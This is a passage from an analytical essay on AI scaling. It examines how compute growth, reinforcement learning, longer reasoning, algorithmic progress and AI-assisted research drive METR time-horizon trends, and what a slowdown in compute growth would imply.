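The table divides METR's trend by the growth in compute to show how much longer tasks would get with each tenfold increase in compute if compute explained the whole trend. The first rate is how fast Anthropic's compute spending is growing, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and the second is the growth in AI chip sales, measured in computing power.

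| Doubling time of the horizon | If compute grows 4× a year | If compute grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 8.5× longer | 25× longer |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | 25× longer | 130× longer |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 46× longer | 330× longer |

The results range from 8.5 to 330, and a different measure of compute would widen the range further. For example, the largest known training run has hardly grown since early 2025, so dividing capability gains by its growth would make the return on compute look extremely large.

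All these figures count improvements that had other causes as gains from compute. While compute grew, developers also found better training methods, collected better data, gave models more tools and let them reason for longer. More spending paid for researchers and data as well as chips. Because these changes happened together, a simple trend over time can't separate their effects.

AI itself has become one of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according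 to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A better method is to compare many models released at about the same time but trained with different amounts of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined results from many tests into one scale of capability and found that each tenfold increase in training compute added roughly the same number of points.

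A straight line on this scale is compatible with exponential growth in the length of task a model can finish. If every ten points doubled that length, steady gains in points would double it at regular intervals. Sceptics and optimists can therefore describe the same progress as constant or explosive, and which description matters to investors depends only on the value of the work.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) used a regression to estimate how much of leading models' performance came from compute, from methods shared across the industry and from methods private to each company. Compute explained 77% of the performance of the best model from late 2022 to mid-2023, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best model from late 2024 to early 2025. The training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold.

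This supports the view that compute mattered most for the best models of that period. But the largest runs also tended to have the best data and staff, so a regression may attribute some of their effect to compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) notes that some better methods help only at large scale, which is a further complication. GPT-4.5 also came before most of the growth in reinforcement learning, so its results are weak evidence about today's models.

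### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers used little compute for this at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. That was 3.75% of the compute for the model's initial training.

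The clearest figures for the gain from a tenfold increase in compute come from the o1 chart in Ord's cost argument and a similar chart for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. Ord measured the slopes of both in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Both charts show scores on AIME, a US school maths contest, but they use different versions of it.

| What increased | By how much | Score | Gain per tenfold increase | Change in the odds of success per tenfold increase |
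|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100× | 33% to 66% | 16–17 points | 2× |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and then o3 | 10,000× | 26% to 88% | 15–16 points | 2.1× |
| Reasoning per answer, o1 | 100× | 20% to 80% | 30 points | 4× |

The last column is calculated from the scores. A score of 20% means odds of 1 to 4 and 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16. That takes two tenfold increases in the compute used for reasoning, but four in the compute used for reinforcement learning.

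Doubling the odds of success is a much larger gain than the 11% cut in prediction error. When a model already succeeds nearly every time, doubling the odds roughly halves its failures. If the same pattern held for each step of a long task, ten times more reinforcement learning would double the length of task the model could complete. Nobody has shown that it does, and results from a contest with short answers are weak evidence of how a model would handle a day of software work.

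Ord emphasises that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is more expensive than the last. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the compute used for initial training increases the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total compute by 5.5, and the one after that multiplies it by another nine. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the point where the two were equal in July 2025.

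He estimated that reinforcement learning compute would have to increase a millionfold to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which he put at about 100 times more initial training. He calls this an educated guess. It is based on how steeply scores rose with compute on one maths contest, and on two older estimates of how far extra compute at answer time can replace training, one of them from models that play board games.

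In November 2025, Ord expected reinforcement learning to produce one or two more jumps in capability before it became too expensive. Progress on tasks whose results can be checked has since sped up, which counts somewhat against his forecast. But developers don't publish how much reinforcement learning they do, and the improvement could also have come from better methods or from longer reasoning, which he expected to continue.

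Evidence from the year before fits his view that extra reinforcement learning brings modest gains. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that developers had greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning without producing a very large jump in capability. The horizon's doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, which is not a dramatic speedup.

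### Whether reinforcement learning has a ceiling

OpenAI's charts cover only the stretch where scores were rising steadily. To see the whole curve, Khatri and colleagues ran experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours and fitted this formula:

**score = R₀ + (A – R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)**

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The value of a tenfold increase depends heavily on how much compute the developer has already used. If B is 1, going from a tenth of C_mid to C_mid raises the gain from 9% to 50% of what is possible. The next tenfold increase brings it to 91%, and the one after that to only 99%.

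In the largest experiment, the researchers fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Their best method had a ceiling of 61% on held-out maths problems. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer had raised that ceiling from 52%.

The ceiling applies to one model trained on one set of problems. A larger model has a higher ceiling and learns faster. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the larger of Khatri and colleagues' two models overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This suggests developers who want more from reinforcement learning also need to keep increasing initial training.

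Two studies from October 2026 mostly support this picture. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* found that the best model size for reinforcement learning grows predictably with available compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that scores usually level off only well beyond the compute most researchers can afford. Before that point, a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points fits about as well.

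That makes the ceiling less of an immediate threat, but also means researchers rarely anticipate it. In the same study, forecasts from both laws were highly reliable for maths at up to twice the compute, and less reliable for coding and planning. A developer deciding whether to pay for a tenfold increase needs a forecast that covers a much larger increase than that.

These experiments are also tiny by the standards of leading developers. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, which can supply 100,000 GPU-hours in 30 minutes, although those GPUs are older and slower than the ones Khatri and colleagues used.

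### Longer reasoning at answer time

A tenfold increase in compute raises test scores by about twice as many points when it is used to let a model reason for longer as when it is used for reinforcement learning. Ord found similar gains from longer reasoning for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. In each case, about 100 times more reasoning raised scores from 20% to 80%. For some combinations of model and test, scores level off earlier.

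Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long reasoning well, and more reinforcement learning reduces the reasoning the model needs to reach a given score. By Ord's measurements, o3 matched o1's results with about a third of the reasoning, after roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning.

Extra reasoning also works better in sequence than in parallel. Sinha and colleagues found that a single longer chain of reasoning greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete, while running the model several times and taking the most common answer made little difference. A company therefore can't get the same benefit by running more copies, so customers have to wait longer for an answer.

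Longer reasoning also changes who takes the financial risk. A developer pays for a larger training run once, before knowing how good the model will be. Longer reasoning adds a cost to every answer, but customers can choose to pay it only when the task is worth it. Suppose a $1 answer is right half the time, and a $10 answer that uses ten times more reasoning is right 80% of the time. The customer pays an extra $9 for 30 percentage points, or $30 for each additional correct answer. That is a low price for finding a software fault that would take an engineer a day to find, but it is far too high for most everyday questions.

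## Whether better software can replace growth in compute

If a leading developer's compute grew only 1.6-fold a year instead of fourfold, better software would keep its models improving, but probably more slowly than now. Much of the software progress of the past decade seems to have depended on growing compute. The main reason to think future progress might depend on it less is that AI systems now do part of the research. Nobody knows how far this extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments.

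Gains from software multiply gains from hardware. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the compute, a developer's existing chips can do the work of three times as many. Researchers call the product effective compute. The table assumes that software currently improves threefold a year.

| Case | Compute, yearly growth | Software, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Time for a tenfold increase |
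|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 4× | 3× | 12× | 11 months |
| Compute slows, software doesn't | 1.6× | 3× | 4.8× | 18 months |
| Software slows in proportion | 1.6× | 1.45× | 2.3× | 33 months |
| Software makes up the loss | 1.6× | 7.5× | 12× | 11 months |

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The usual measure of algorithmic progress is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain score and a new one needs 25, the gain is four.

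Researchers can measure a new method's effect directly by training a model with and without it. To cover a decade, they usually collect results from many published models, work out how much of the improvement came from growth in compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms. That remainder also includes other improvements, such as better training data.

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the second approach to hundreds of language models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach the same result had halved about every eight months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, or 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has since argued that the 22,000-fold figure may be about ten times too high, because models with better methods also tended to be larger.

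Later estimates of the yearly rate are similar. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI wrote that better training techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5 times a year from METR's time horizons, which also reflect improvements made after initial training. Its 95% range is about 2 to 37, so the rate is very uncertain.

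### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models, and removed improvements one at a time to see how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

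The improvements also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make a modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, which reads text one word at a time. The measured gain was 7.9 times. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into fragments, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word) raised the total to about 76 times, leaving a 290-fold gap.

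The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the larger training runs of 2017 gave a factor of about 77. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run.

At the compute levels of 2023, the researchers estimate a total gain of 3,360 times, made up of three parts:

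| Source of the gain | Estimated size in 2023 | Does it grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | Yes |
| Dividing compute better between model size and data (the Chinchilla rule) | 3.7× | Yes |
| All the other improvements counted | 2.6× | No |

The first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Much of the measured algorithmic progress would then be a side effect of growing compute. Developers adopted the Transformer once, but its advantage over the LSTM grew with each larger training run, so it counts as new progress every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of growing mixture-of-experts models improves 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, while its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold.

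If training runs stopped growing, this kind of gain would stop too. New inventions could still help, but they might be harder to find, because a method that helps a lot at large scale can provide little benefit, or even make results worse, in a small test.

The experiments are much better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, while Chinchilla had 70 billion, so the 2023 figures rely on a very long extrapolation. The two compute-dependent changes still made up most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the two curves by 25% either way. But the study stops at 2023, before reasoning models, so it doesn't show whether the gains from those models depend on scale. By one estimate it cites, those gains were worth as much as ten times more initial training.

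### A forecast of time horizons under a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizons. Their model has three parts:

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve as developers run experiments, so the rate of improvement depends on the compute available for experiments. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out.
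3. Compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate.

Algorithmic progress eventually settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. The time horizon then grows in proportion to compute, so if compute doubles half as often, the time horizon does too.

The researchers tested the first part on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. The horizon rose steadily with compute, at a similar rate in both families. By their figures, ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer if the algorithms stay the same. It becomes nearly eight times longer if they also count the algorithmic progress that ten times more experimental compute would bring. That is close to the factor of 8.5 calculated earlier from METR's record since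 2019.

This measures the return on compute more directly than a trend over time does, but it comes from only two model families, and METR's horizons for most of these models were inferred from other tests. The gains also seemed to shrink for the largest models.

For the forecast, the researchers used OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Projected delay |
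|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If compute brings smaller returns at the highest levels, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

These dates already look too late. The forecast assumed that horizons would keep doubling every seven months, as they had since 2019. At that pace, they would have grown from about one hour in March 2025 to roughly 7 hours by November 2026. METR now measures horizons of up to 27 hours, though on a new set of tasks, and finds a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) in the second half of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

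The faster pace also casts doubt on the model. In the OpenAI data behind it, compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so for horizons to grow tenfold a year, compute should have to grow about tenfold too. But OpenAI's computing power grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so something else must have sped up progress, such as better training methods or AI doing research.

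The model could still be right about the direction. If horizon growth remains proportional to compute growth, a fall in compute growth from fourfold to 1.6-fold would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from 3.6 months to nearly 11. The horizon would then take about 28 months to grow from 27 hours to a month, instead of 9.

### How much research AI already does

Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the supply of researchers doesn't limit progress, so in their model adding millions of AI researchers would change nothing. This rules out what some forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their model holds only until such a process begins.

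AI's part in research has grown quickly. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that the rate at which its agents completed two- to four-hour research tasks without help doubled to 46% between March and October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the rate rose from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

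The average researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. This figure doesn't measure how much useful work the agents did, and staff still complained about their judgment. Of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that staff discussed, they said people had come up with them, but they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

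The agents' abilities are also uneven. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Research needs all its steps, so if agents did three-quarters of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, it would go only four times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, therefore distinguishes between AI getting cheaper at tasks it can already do and AI learning tasks that only people could do.

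The best evidence that AI assistance speeds up AI progress is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. The estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

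But training compute is only part of what a developer uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses this formula, proposed by Ryan Greenblatt:

**software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

To double the pace with labour alone, a company would need 3.5 times as much labour. If it also doubled its research compute, it would need only twice the labour, and compute would account for 45% of the speedup. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50%. Anthropic did have more compute to use, since Epoch AI's estimates imply that its total grew nearly sixfold in 2025. If Tadepalli is right, part of the recent speedup would disappear if compute growth slowed.

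### Can research labour replace experiments?

Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a week, and it hires 90 more researchers. If every idea needs one full-sized experiment, the laboratory still tests only ten ideas a week, and the elasticity is zero. If the new staff can choose better experiments, catch mistakes before a run starts, or learn the same thing from smaller tests, research speeds up and the elasticity is higher.

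The table shows how much faster research would go if labour increased while experimental compute stayed the same, using a standard formula that gives both inputs equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× |

If the elasticity is below 1, adding labour can speed up research only up to a limit. At 0.5, for example, research can never go more than twice as fast. The limit disappears at 1 or above, and Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of exactly 1, so it assumes there is no limit, which is the point in dispute.

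*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour for leading AI developers. The estimate is based on how companies change their mix of staff and compute as the relative cost of the two changes. In the baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes, which would let AI researchers speed up progress a great deal without more chips. In a second version, which accounts for experiments growing as leading models do, the elasticity was near zero. The data were limited, especially on wages and research compute, so which result holds depends on whether useful experiments have to be close in size to the best models.

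Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in a 2025 article that small experiments can teach researchers a lot and that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more of them. He expected compute to become a serious obstacle only after AI had made a lot of progress. The findings on Transformers and LSTMs count against his argument, because small experiments would have greatly understated the value of the Transformer, the most important invention of the period.

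OpenAI's experience suggests that compute is already scarce. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes compute as a limit that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. In August, security rules forced OpenAI to cut the chips used for reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly used about 85% of the freed capacity for work on other models. They evidently had experiments waiting, though this doesn't show how valuable those experiments were.

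The version of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model that includes labour can be used to estimate roughly how much AI would have to contribute. It also has an elasticity of 1, and in it, each yearly doubling of compute adds about twice as much to horizon growth as each yearly doubling of research labour. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.6-fold a year, total research labour, human and AI, would have to grow about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold over three years, to keep horizons growing at the old rate.

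Better software might not replace growth in compute, even if AI automated the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if the developer has enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers could then invent far better methods, but the developer's models would improve little until it had more chips.

### Getting more work from the same chips

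AI researchers also need chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this kind of spending had recently doubled about every month. Six more months at that rate would bring the median to over $150,000 a day, so developers will have to make agents much cheaper to run or accept that agent use will grow more slowly.

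Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Part of the drop comes from smaller models catching up with older, larger ones, and part from serving software that wastes less of a chip's time. If growth in compute slowed, these savings would still bring existing abilities to more users, but they don't by themselves improve the best models.

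In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. Not all of this gain came from software, because newer chips also have faster memory and better links.

If compute growth fell to 1.6-fold and this extra gain continued, agent capacity would still grow about 2.8-fold a year. To reach tenfold growth in research labour, developers would also have to make each agent nearly four times as productive every year, or give research a larger share of their chips. Taking chips from customers would help only temporarily. Dylan Patel estimates that a leading lab uses about half its compute for research and 40% to serve customers, so even if it stopped serving customers, its research compute wouldn't quite double.
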